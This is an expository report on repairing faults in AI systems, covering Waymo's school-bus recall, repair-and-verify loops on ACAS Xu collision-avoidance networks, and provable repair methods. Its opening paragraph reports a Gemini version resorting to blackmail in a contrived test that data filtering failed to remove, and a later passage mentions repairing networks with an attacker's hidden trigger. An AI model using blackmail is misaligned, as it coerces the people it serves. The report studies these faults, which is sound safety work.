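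Training a new model does not necessarily remove an old fault either, because developers often train new models on answers written by earlier ones. Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing examples of bad behaviour from such data often works surprisingly poorly. They studied a version of Gemini that sometimes got confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the earlier model's answers with those of a different model removed both behaviours, but dropping the same prompts from the training data did not. They do not know which features of the remaining data pass the behaviours on, so developers cannot yet rely on a filter to find them.

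## Waymo and school buses: violations after a recall

Developers can attack a Go program or a chatbot as often as they like before releasing a new version, but some failures of driverless cars appear only in traffic, as does much of the evidence about whether a fix worked. In November 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, updated its software to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. The cars kept doing so after the update, and a year later US regulators were still asking why.

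### How an update made stopped cars drive on

Every US state bans drivers from passing a stopped school bus that has its stop arm, a folding stop sign, extended. Waymo explained why its cars had done so in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the company filed on December 10, 2025. NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates vehicle safety in the US. Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of August 20, which it deployed widely in mid-September. By its account, the failure happened in four steps:

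1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software predicted what other road users were about to do. The August release had changed the method for making these predictions.
3. With the new method, the software sometimes concluded that the car was blocking the school bus or another "priority vehicle", such as a public bus.
4. A feature that keeps Waymo's cars out of the way of such vehicles made the car drive on, although the school bus's signals were still active.

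The feature in step 4 was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. The update therefore turned right decisions into wrong ones, something like negative flips, by changing a different part of the software.

The first case Waymo knows of happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a school bus and along its whole left side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after a media report about the Atlanta incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

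Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in such events. On October 30 the company decided on an urgent fix outside its normal release schedule and updated its cars in stages between November 5 and November 17. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. The update also included other improvements around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

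Waymo's filing describes a software change but does not mention retraining a neural network, so the company may have changed a rule, retrained a network, or done both. A rule that prioritises staying stopped would resemble the patch that kept KataGo from passing too early, which worked regardless of the network's output. But the rule would help only when the car had correctly recognised a school bus with active signals.

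Phil Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, suspects that machine learning played a larger part. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he speculates that Waymo had switched to end-to-end learning, in which training shapes the whole path from sensor data to driving decisions. He had predicted that such systems would handle ordinary traffic better but be harder to correct in unusual situations. Waymo has not confirmed this explanation, so the case is weak evidence about retraining, though it is better evidence of how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a fix has worked.

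### Violations during and after the rollout

The most detailed public record comes from the school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses. By late October 2025, the cameras had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses 12 times. On November 5, the first day of the rollout, Waymo wrote to the district that it had made "certain software updates", according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

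The district replied on November 20. Its lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Five came after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

Those five violations do not show that the fix had failed, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the latest of the 19 violations to November 14, three days before Waymo finished updating the fleet. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* dates the update to November 17 and then reports five more incidents "after Waymo said it had made software updates", so a reader could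 easily think they happened after the rollout.

Later violations are harder to explain away:

- **December 1, 2025:** A car passed a bus while students were boarding, as shown in a video that the district's police chief described in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.
- **December 11, 13 and 19, and January 12, 2026:** Four more violations brought the district's total to 24, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.
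- **Early March 2026:** A district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo had received 25 tickets since August.

A recall is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo had installed the remedy in all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, so the recall on December 10 did not change the cars. Koopman counts the November update and the December recall as two failed fixes, but according to Waymo they were the same fix.

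Waymo gathered new data in December. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered the company a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, he says Waymo brought two cars and worked there for four hours, but "after that, they had another two or three violations".

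In January Waymo told Fox 7 Austin that the session had covered "various light patterns and conditions" and that it was still reviewing the results. Waymo did not say whether it would use the recordings to train a network or only to test one. Koopman writes that Waymo created extra training data for unusual cases, which may refer to this session. Since the company may not yet have used the data, the later violations don't show that retraining on it failed. Four hours in a parking lot would in any case capture few of the streets, weather conditions and traffic situations where cars encounter school buses.

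On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the remedy had worked. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025. It will also look for the causes of those later incidents, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. A recall query does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy inadequate.

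### In which sense the fault came back

A car never meets exactly the same scene twice, so road driving cannot show whether an old failure has returned on the same input. Waymo could check this by replaying its recordings of past incidents through the new software. The company says it validated the fix before deploying it, but its filing does not describe the tests.

The original fault could also have survived in situations that the fix did not cover. A car might still decide that it was blocking another vehicle and drive on, perhaps because it had misread the bus's lights. NHTSA has not published the causes of the later incidents.

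The one later violation with a detailed public account had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes it. On the morning of January 12, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus coming the other way. Its software sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee who helps the cars in unclear situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally during the same stop.

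The car would probably have stayed stopped if the assistant had given the right answer. Changing the feature that makes cars yield to priority vehicles could not have prevented this violation. But the driving software also contributed, because it could not determine with confidence whether the signals were active and acted on the assistant's wrong answer. Waymo could train its assistants better, improve how the cars recognise bus signals, or require a second opinion before a car drives on. A camera on the bus records the same violation whether the assistant or the software was at fault.

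Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation did not fit many of the earlier incidents either. The explanation concerns cars that had stopped or were stopping, but many videos show cars that did not visibly slow down. Local reporters who reviewed the videos also saw cars drive past a bus's first stop arm, stop abruptly alongside the bus, and then pass the second arm. Hafezizadeh says that some cars did not stop before reaching the bus.

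Waymo's figures support part of this argument. In its filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all between September 25 and November 14. The Austin district alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven had some other cause or one that Waymo had not identified. The district's count also starts on August 19, before the August release. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, some of which may also predate the release.

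The cars therefore probably had more than one fault from the start. Waymo never claimed that its explanation covered every violation, and its unspecified "other enhancements" may have addressed some of the rest. Even a complete fix for the fault described in the filing could have left cars passing buses for other reasons.

### Whether violations became rarer

A majority of incidents after the fix could still mean that the fix helped, because the period after it was much longer. From the August release to the end of the rollout was about 13 weeks. From then until NHTSA opened its query was about 51 weeks. If a share s of the incidents came after the fix, the weekly rates compare as follows:

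rate after / rate before = (s / 51) / ((1 − s) / 13)

NHTSA has said only that "a majority" of the incidents came after the fix and keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing. If that majority was 51%, the weekly rate fell by almost three-quarters. If it was 80%, the rate stayed about the same, and if it was 90%, the rate more than doubled.

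This calculation assumes that NHTSA counted incidents over the whole period. If it stopped counting earlier, the same majority would be worse for Waymo. School holidays, changes in the number of cars, and greater attention after the first reports would also affect the comparison.

The Austin tickets allow a better comparison, because the same cameras recorded violations before and after the fix. The district counted 19 violations in the roughly 13 weeks up to November 17. It issued six more tickets by early March, over about the same number of school weeks, excluding the Thanksgiving and winter holidays. This fall of about two-thirds is unlikely to be chance, but it does not show which change was responsible, since Waymo may have altered other things during the winter. NHTSA's majority probably depends on incidents in other places, or on ones that never led to a ticket.

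In November 2025 Waymo said that the update had meaningfully improved its cars' performance, and in December that they now did better than human drivers in these situations. A year later it told reporters that it had received "no citations since March", a claim that Bot Mutiny reports but could not check. At the autumn 2025 rate, Austin alone would have issued about 30 tickets in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, and even at the winter rate about nine. If Waymo's statement is complete, violations in Austin had become much rarer by then. But a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket, especially where buses have no cameras.

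The comparison with human drivers is less clear. Koopman calculated 12 violations per 100 Waymo cars, based on 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200, and estimated about 1 per 100 for other cars in the area. But NHTSA's figures from October 2025 (about 2,000 vehicles and two million miles a week) imply that each Waymo car drives about 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four times as much as a typical private car. Adjusting for mileage would shrink the gap from about twelvefold to about threefold. Most of the 24 violations also happened before the fix was complete. The most useful figure would be the share of school bus encounters that end in a violation, for Waymo's cars and for human drivers on the same roads. Waymo says its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", but it gave no violation rate with that figure.

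The district's police also point out that about 98% of the drivers they ticketed in the autumn did not get a second ticket. "The Waymos were not learning", an assistant chief told The Texas Tribune. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because its fleet encounters far more buses than any one driver does. But a fault in shared software can cause violations in every car until the company fixes it.

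### Miles driven on older software

Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, before the release that introduced the fault. Koopman argues that such totals provide little evidence about the current software, because most of the miles were driven by other versions. A test developer has the same problem after retraining a network, because results from the old weights no longer count towards a bound for the new ones.

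At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles between the wide deployment in mid-September and the start of the rollout on November 5. Those miles tested the August release and revealed the fault. The earlier 100 million miles were also some evidence about that release, since much of the cars' behaviour probably stayed the same. But nobody could have known in advance which behaviour would carry over. The feature that made the cars drive on had been harmless throughout the earlier driving.

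Waymo says its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That average covers every kind of street and situation, so it could stay excellent even if the cars handled one rare situation badly.

### Whether to keep driving while a fix is unproven

In its November letter, the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped or planned to. Waymo declined to stop, saying the update had already improved performance. The district could not force it to, and Texas had barred cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017.

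Waymo also stresses that none of the violations led to a collision. That is weak evidence of safety, because collisions are extremely rare even when people break this law. Human drivers in the US illegally pass stopped school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to an association of school transport directors that Blad cites. Other vehicles killed 36 children near school buses in the ten years to 2023. Even if all of these deaths involved an illegal pass, there would be only about one death per 12 million illegal passes. A few dozen violations without a collision are therefore almost no evidence of how safely the cars passed. Based on the same figures, the risk from each violation was probably small, which helps Waymo's case for staying on the road.

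Koopman rejects that trade-off. He thinks a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, and that a good average does not excuse breaking a clear rule. He proposes removing stopped school buses from the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which a driverless system is supposed to work. Waymo would then keep its cars away from such buses as far as possible, and any car that met one would shut down safely.

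Such a restriction can work even if the company has not found or repaired the fault. But if the car must recognise a school bus to avoid it, the restriction may fail for the same reason as before. Limits based on school hours or published bus stops do not depend on what the car detects. Koopman also suggests treating every stopped school bus as if children were boarding, so the car does not have to interpret the bus's lights.

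Stopping the cars for eight hours a day would leave riders without the service during those hours. If Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, sending those riders to human drivers could cause more harm than it prevents. Limits around bus stops would disrupt the service less.

Restricting driverless service would also reduce the evidence about whether the fix works. If the fleet meets 3,000 school buses a week, then by the 3/N rule, three weeks without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 3,000. But collecting that evidence with driverless cars would expose children to an unproven fix. Waymo could collect it at less risk by following Koopman's suggestion to put human safety drivers in the cars near school buses, provided it counted every time a driver had to step in.

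Waymo has accepted restrictions for other faults. After its cars drove into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to a 2026 NHTSA recall notice. In another 2026 recall, for cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways, NHTSA said Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a remedy.

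*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were back on freeways by October 2026 and had 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. The company then ended freeway trips nationwide, and it was still working on a fix at the end of November.

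## Aircraft collision avoidance: repairing and verifying in a loop

Waymo had to learn from traffic whether its fix had worked, because nobody can check every scene a car might encounter. If a network is small and its specification is precise, a verifier can check every input. Developers can then alternate between retraining and verifying until the verifier proves that the network meets the specification. Researchers often try this on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

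### The networks and one of their specifications

ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of about 2 GB. Engineers trained 45 small networks, totaling less than 3 MB, to replace the table. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked this early prototype with a verifier of the same name.

Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are too close in altitude. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score.

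These networks are well suited to proof because they are tiny and have written specifications. Each has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights, compared with more than 700,000 weights in SqueezeNet, and takes 5 numbers as input, compared with 784 for an image of a handwritten digit. Katz and colleagues set out ten properties that the networks should satisfy. Testing could not replace a proof. Earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, and even if none had failed, the 3/N rule would only put an upper bound of 1 in 500,000 on the failure rate.

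The property that later repair studies used most is φ₂. In words, if the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself, "clear of conflict" must never be the worst advice. In symbols, with y for the scores, distance in feet and speeds in feet per second:

if distance ≥ 55,947.691, own speed ≥ 1,145 and intruder speed ≤ 60,

then y_clear ≤ max(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)

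A network can meet this modest requirement and still advise a sharp turn away from a slow aircraft ten miles off, as long as some other advice scores worse than "clear of conflict".

Reluplex found counterexamples to φ₂ in 35 of the 36 networks it checked. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising it when the intruder is far away.

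A more worrying counterexample involved another property, φ₈. If the aircraft are well separated in altitude and the previous advice was a weak left turn, φ₈ allows only "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn. One network broke this rule on an input where its advice also disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the plan was to fix it by retraining.

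### How the loop works

Counterexample-guided repair alternates between a verifier and a training step:

1. Run the verifier on the current network. If it proves the specification, stop.
2. Otherwise, save the counterexample that it found.
3. Change the weights so that the network gives an allowed output on every counterexample saved so far, while doing its ordinary job as well as possible.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new weights.

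To write this down, let s(x) measure how comfortably the network meets the specification on input x. It is zero or more if the output is allowed and negative if it is not. For φ₂, s(x) is the highest score among the four turns minus the score for "clear of conflict". If θ stands for the weights and J(θ) for the cost of poor performance on the ordinary task, the aim is to

minimise J(θ), subject to s(x) ≥ 0 for all x in X

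X usually contains infinitely many inputs, so this amounts to infinitely many requirements. Step 3 deals with only the finite number the verifier has found so far.

Step 3 requires the new network to get every saved failure right, which ordinary retraining does not. KataGo's nine rounds of attack and defence followed a similar pattern, but without a verifier they could not end in a proof.

If the loop stops, the verifier has just checked every input in X with the final weights and found no violation. This is a deterministic guarantee, however erratic the retraining was. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, add that the repaired network also has the lowest objective value that the specification permits, at least among similar weights. This is because step 3 minimized the objective subject to only some of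 the requirements, and the resulting weights turned out to meet all of them.

Everything therefore depends on whether the loop stops.

### A loop that never ends

Boetius and colleagues give an example with a single weight, θ. The model outputs θ − x, which must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1, and |θ| should be as small as possible. The right answer is θ = 1.

The loop starts at θ = 0, where every x above 0 is a counterexample. Suppose the verifier returns 1/6. The smallest θ that corrects it is 1/6, but larger values of x still fail, and the verifier returns one of those:

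| Round | θ before | Counterexample x | Output θ − x | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | −1/12 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 | −1/20 | 3/10 |
| 4 | 3/10 | 1/3 | −1/30 | 1/3 |
| N | 1/2 − 1/(N + 1) | 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) | negative | 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) |

After 100 rounds θ is about 0.490, and it never reaches 1/2. Every x the verifier returned was a real counterexample, and the loop corrected each one, but the model still fails on every input from 1/2 to 1.

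Now suppose the verifier always returns the worst violation, the x with the most negative output. At θ = 0, that is x = 1. Correcting it requires θ = 1. The next check finds no counterexample, so the loop ends after one correction.

### When the loop is certain to stop

Boetius and colleagues proved results for several kinds of model:

| Model | Inputs the specification covers | Counterexample returned | Certain to stop? |
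|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded, with flat sides | Worst violation | Yes |
| Single neuron | A box (a range for each input) | Worst violation | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst violation | Unresolved |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst violation | No |
| Any of these | Any | Any counterexample | No |

For linear models, the proof that the loop stops uses the corners of the input box. A linear model's output changes at a constant rate in any direction, so its lowest value over a box occurs at a corner. A box with five inputs has 2⁵ = 32 corners. Once the loop has saved a corner, every later version of the model must be correct there, so the verifier cannot return that corner again. The loop therefore stops after at most 32 corrections. A single neuron isn't linear, but with the other inputs held fixed, its output only rises or only falls as one input increases, so at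 least one corner again has the lowest output.

In a network with several neurons, the worst point can lie anywhere inside the box, and it can move when the weights change. Consider a small network that outputs

max(0, x − c) + max(0, c − x) − 0.1

for x from 0 to 1. The output dips below zero near x = c. If c = 0.5, the worst violation is at x = 0.5. Moving c to 0.6 corrects that input, but now the worst violation is at 0.6. The repair has shifted the failure region instead of removing it. In this case the loop soon finishes, because six moves in the same direction push the dip out of the range altogether. In a larger network there is no short list of corners to exhaust, and the verifier might go on finding new points.

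If inputs are unbounded, repeated repairs can make the weights grow without limit. Boetius and colleagues built a network with one weight, θ, and two outputs, max(0, −θ) and max(0, θ − x). The outputs must add up to at least 1 for every number x, and max(0, −θ) should be as small as possible. The solution is θ = −1. But if the loop starts at θ = 5, the verifier can return x = 5, where both outputs are zero. Raising θ to 6 corrects this fault while keeping max(0, −θ) at zero. The verifier can then return x = 6, and θ can keep increasing forever, moving further from −1. This problem does not arise for ACAS Xu because each network accepts only a limited range of distances, even though φ₂ sets no upper limit on distance.

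### Whether anyone has settled the question

As of November 2026, nobody seems to have proved or disproved that the repair loop always stops for networks with bounded inputs. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the loop is not generally guaranteed to stop. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) still cite Boetius and colleagues for the point that repair by fine-tuning is not guaranteed to stop or even to make progress.

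An older argument comes close to an answer. Mutapcic and Boyd (2008), in *Cutting-Set Methods for Robust Convex Optimization with Pessimizing Oracles*, studied the same loop for general optimisation problems and allowed it to stop once the worst violation was no larger than a small tolerance V. Suppose one version violates the specification by more than V on some input. Every later version must meet the specification on that input, so its s(x) there is higher by more than V. If s(x) can change by at most G for each unit of distance the weights move, the two sets of weights are more than V/G apart. The same holds for every pair of versions, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit into a bounded space. For n weights inside a ball of radius R,

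number of versions before the loop stops ≤ (2RG/V + 1)ⁿ

The formula in Mutapcic and Boyd omits the 2, which makes no difference to the argument.

The reasoning does not depend on the model being linear, so it also applies to a network with bounded inputs and weights. Developers can avoid the tolerated violation by making step 3 meet the requirement at each saved counterexample by a margin of at least V. The loop then stops with a full proof, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns, unless step 3 fails to find suitable weights.

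The bound is too large to be a useful guarantee in practice. For an ACAS Xu network, n is about 13,000, so even if 2RG/V were only 9, the bound would be 10 to the power 13,000. Gradient descent also isn't guaranteed to succeed at step 3. The question remains open for the loop as Boetius and colleagues define it, which requires no margin and sets no limit on the weights.

Kresse and colleagues get a guarantee by using a different kind of controller, which divides all possible situations into a finite number of cells and assigns one action to each. Their repair method changes only the actions in selected cells. They prove that the method always stops, although it may return "unknown" instead of a repaired controller.

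Kresse and colleagues' method also addresses a limitation of properties such as φ₂, which apply to one piece of advice at a time. A car heading for an obstacle may already be going too fast to brake, so the mistake to repair came several steps before the crash. When the verifier finds a future collision, the method works backwards to the latest point at which a different action would still have avoided it. They tested it on three simulated control tasks, not on ACAS Xu.

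*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers whether a network can be repaired by changing no more than a fixed number of weights. It proves upper limits on how hard this is to decide, and conjectures that it is as hard as those limits allow. If so, deciding whether a network can be repaired this way is probably harder than verifying the network.

### How the loop performs in practice

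Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, turned the loop into a working tool. To save time, it starts with a falsifier and calls the verifier only when the falsifier finds nothing more. For step 3 it continues ordinary training with an extra penalty for each saved counterexample:

loss = ordinary loss + Σᵢ μᵢ · max(0, −s(xᵢ))

Each μᵢ starts at 1 and doubles whenever training ends with that counterexample still uncorrected. After ten doublings, the penalty has 1,024 times its original weight.

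The training data for ACAS Xu are not public, so the researchers sampled random inputs and used the original network's outputs as the correct answers. SpecRepair repaired 28 of 36 problems within three hours each. Six others timed out, and the verifier was inconclusive on the remaining two.

All 28 successes were repairs of φ₂, the property whose violations had turned out to be acceptable. SpecRepair ran out of time on φ₈, the property whose discrepancy engineers had wanted to fix. The test included only one φ₈ problem, so this doesn't show that the method can't repair φ₈, but the success rate reflects repairs of only one, undemanding property.

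The image tests used a different kind of specification, which requires the network's answer to stay the same when every pixel of a given image changes by up to 0.03. SpecRepair succeeded on all 100 problems with handwritten digits and on 88 of 100 with CIFAR-10 photographs.

Boetius and colleagues then used SpecRepair's training step to compare the two ways of choosing counterexamples. They modified one verifier to either stop at the first counterexample or continue until it found the worst one. Besides ACAS Xu and handwritten digits, they used a network with 20 hidden units that predicts whether two particles will collide, and networks that estimate a number's position in a sorted database. Each digit problem covered 25 images, and each particle problem covered 10 inputs.

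| Benchmark | Repair problems | Repaired, worst violation | Repaired, first found | Median accuracy after repair (worst, first found) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, φ₂ | 34 | 28 | 34 | 99.6%, 99.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 50 | 48 | 50 | 97.4%, 97.5% |
| Particle collisions | 100 | 90 | 90 | 89.8%, 90.2% |
| Database index | 50 | 46 | 46 | 90.9%, 90.9% |

The method without a guarantee did at least as well on every benchmark. Searching for the worst violation usually took fewer rounds, but each round took longer because the verifier had to prove that no worse violation existed. On ACAS Xu and the digits, the extra failed repairs were timeouts.

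Bauer-Marquart and colleagues had earlier reported that the worst violations led to *more* successful repairs. The two findings are compatible because they found their severe violations with a fast falsifier, which searches for violations without proving anything.

### Why arbitrary counterexamples worked

Boetius and colleagues saw no sign of an endless loop in any failed repair. The runs either reached the time limit or got stuck at step 3, unable to correct all the saved counterexamples at once. The researchers leave open why first-found counterexamples work so well, but the one-weight example suggests some reasons.

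The loop runs forever in that example only if the verifier always returns a counterexample a little above the last one and never above 1/2. There is no reason to expect a verifier to do this. If it picked x at random from the inputs that still failed, each correction would remove half of the remaining failure region on average.

The software also required each saved counterexample to satisfy the specification by a margin of 0.0001. In the example, this would raise θ by more than 0.0001 each round, so even the unhelpful verifier would finish within 10,000 rounds. A verifier choosing at random would need about ten rounds.

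Real training probably helps too. In the theory, step 3 makes the smallest possible correction, which in the example leaves the model correct at the saved input but wrong just beyond it. Gradient descent takes steps of finite size and tends to change the answers on similar inputs, so one correction may remove a large part of a failure region.

These reasons make an endless loop unlikely, but a repair can still fail because sometimes no suitable weights exist. Boetius and colleagues showed this with 100 linear models from the database task, for which checking the corners gives an exact answer. Under the stricter of two error limits, only 72 of the models could meet their specification with any weights. SpecRepair, which the researchers limited to two rounds, repaired 58.

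Falsifiers gave mixed results. A standard attack program made repair fastest in 70% of the digit problems, but on ACAS Xu it generally found no counterexamples, even though every network tested violated φ₂.

### What repair did to accuracy

A network that always gave "clear of conflict" the lowest score would satisfy φ₂ but be useless, so a repair also has to preserve the rest of the network's behaviour. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with another tool, nRepair, which repaired 29 of the ACAS Xu problems to SpecRepair's 28. But the networks repaired by nRepair typically gave the same advice as the originals on only 87.6% of test inputs, compared with 99.5% for those repaired by SpecRepair.

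On images, the accuracy lost to repair depended on how much the specification covered. SpecRepair's digit network was 97.8% accurate before repair. Median accuracy fell to 96.0% after repairs that protected one image and to 93.1% after repairs that protected ten at once. Boetius and colleagues used a different digit network, whose accuracy stayed at about 97% after repairs that protected 25 images. They acknowledge that specifications of this size have no practical relevance, since the training set contains 60,000 images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 69.6%, probably because the original network had not finished learning and the repair gave it more training.

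For ACAS Xu, "accuracy" means agreement with the original network, so a repair with high accuracy also preserves most of that network's other faults. Boetius and colleagues measured it on a grid of more than 24 million inputs, leaving out the counterexamples. With first-found counterexamples, the median agreement was 99.5%, which means the advice changed at about 120,000 grid points where φ₂ did not require it. Agreement doesn't measure whether those changes were improvements.

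One repaired network, N₂,₇, did far worse. When Boetius and colleagues used SpecRepair's own falsifier in the loop, it passed verification but agreed with the original on only 14.5% of the grid, the same figure reported in the earlier SpecRepair study. The network's scores had moved by only 0.16 on average, not much more than in the other networks. Probably several pieces of advice had nearly equal scores over much of the grid, so a slight shift changed which was lowest. When the loop instead used only first-found counterexamples from the verifier, the repaired network agreed with the original on 99.5% of the grid. Both repaired versions satisfy φ₂, so proving that property does not reveal how much a repair changed the network's advice.

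Proving φ₂ for a repaired network doesn't show that the other properties still hold. Katz and colleagues proved on all 42 networks they checked that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Developers have to repeat those proofs after any repair that changes the weights. They can instead include several properties in the loop from the start, but this makes every round harder. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tried this with five properties on one network, N₂,₉. SpecRepair had repaired φ₂ alone on that network, but it ran out of time with all five.

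## Repair methods that give a proof or a probability bound

In a repair loop, the guarantee comes from the verifier's final check, however many times the weights were changed. Other methods calculate a repair so that, if the calculation succeeds, the repair is proven correct. Some of these proofs cover only a list of inputs, while others cover every input in a region. A third group of methods aims to limit how often the network fails on inputs drawn from some distribution.

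### Correct on every listed input

It is hard to find new weights that provably correct every failure on a list, even if developers change only one layer. In many networks, each hidden unit is a ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). Changing a weight therefore changes both the value that the unit passes on and which inputs switch it on.

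A tiny network from Sotoudeh and Thakur shows the problem. For an input x between 0 and 2, it computes

y = −max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

The output is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Suppose the specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at the first input and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Raising the weight in the second unit from 1 to 2 changes the unit from max(0, x − 1) to max(0, 2x − 1). Its line gets steeper, but it also switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. Because changing weights can change which units are on, a solver would have to consider a vast number of on/off combinations in a network with hundreds of units.

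PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool, repairs a network without changing which units are on for any input. It uses two copies of the network. The first keeps the old weights and is used only to determine which units are on. The second calculates the output, and each of its units is on exactly when the matching unit in the first copy is on. PRDNN changes weights only in the second copy.

Let a be the change in the first unit's weight, b the change in the second unit's weight, and c the change in the second unit's constant. The outputs are then

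- at x = 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5a
- at x = 1.5: −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

Both outputs are linear in a, b and c, so the specification becomes a short list of linear inequalities. Finding the smallest total change that satisfies them is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. The answer is a = 0.6, b ≈ 1.133 and c = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

For any network and any single layer, the same idea gives

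f_new(x) = f(x) + J(x) · Δ

where Δ lists the changes to that layer's weights and J(x) lists how fast the output changes with each of them. In an ordinary network this would be an approximation, but with two copies it is exact. If the linear programme has a solution, every listed input is right. If it has none, no change to that layer of the second copy can correct the whole list.

The repaired network has twice as many weights, and its output can jump. In the example, the new formula is −1.6x just below x = 1 and about 0.533x − 1 just above it, so the output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) rules out using the method to control robots because of these jumps. Repairing the last layer causes no jumps, because no ReLU comes after it.

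A successor called APRNN keeps the network's original architecture, so a repaired ReLU network is still an ordinary ReLU network, and its output has no jumps. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that APRNN also reduces repair to a linear programme.

Majd and colleagues also keep the original architecture, but their method requires a harder calculation. Their tool treats the on or off state of each affected unit, for each listed input, as a separate yes-or-no choice. They used it on a small network that controls the ankle of a prosthetic leg. With 150 listed inputs and a layer of 32 units, the solver has to settle 4,800 such choices. Their theorem covers only the listed inputs.

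Using a solver does not in itself guarantee that the failing inputs will be classified correctly. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) finds patterns of on and off units that usually accompany each right answer, then solves for weights that give the failing inputs the right pattern. It infers these patterns from examples, so an input can have the right pattern and still get the wrong answer. It also builds a separate network for each class and combines them. The method raised accuracy by up to 45.56 percentage points on images containing an attacker's hidden trigger, but by only 0.20 points on ordinary images.

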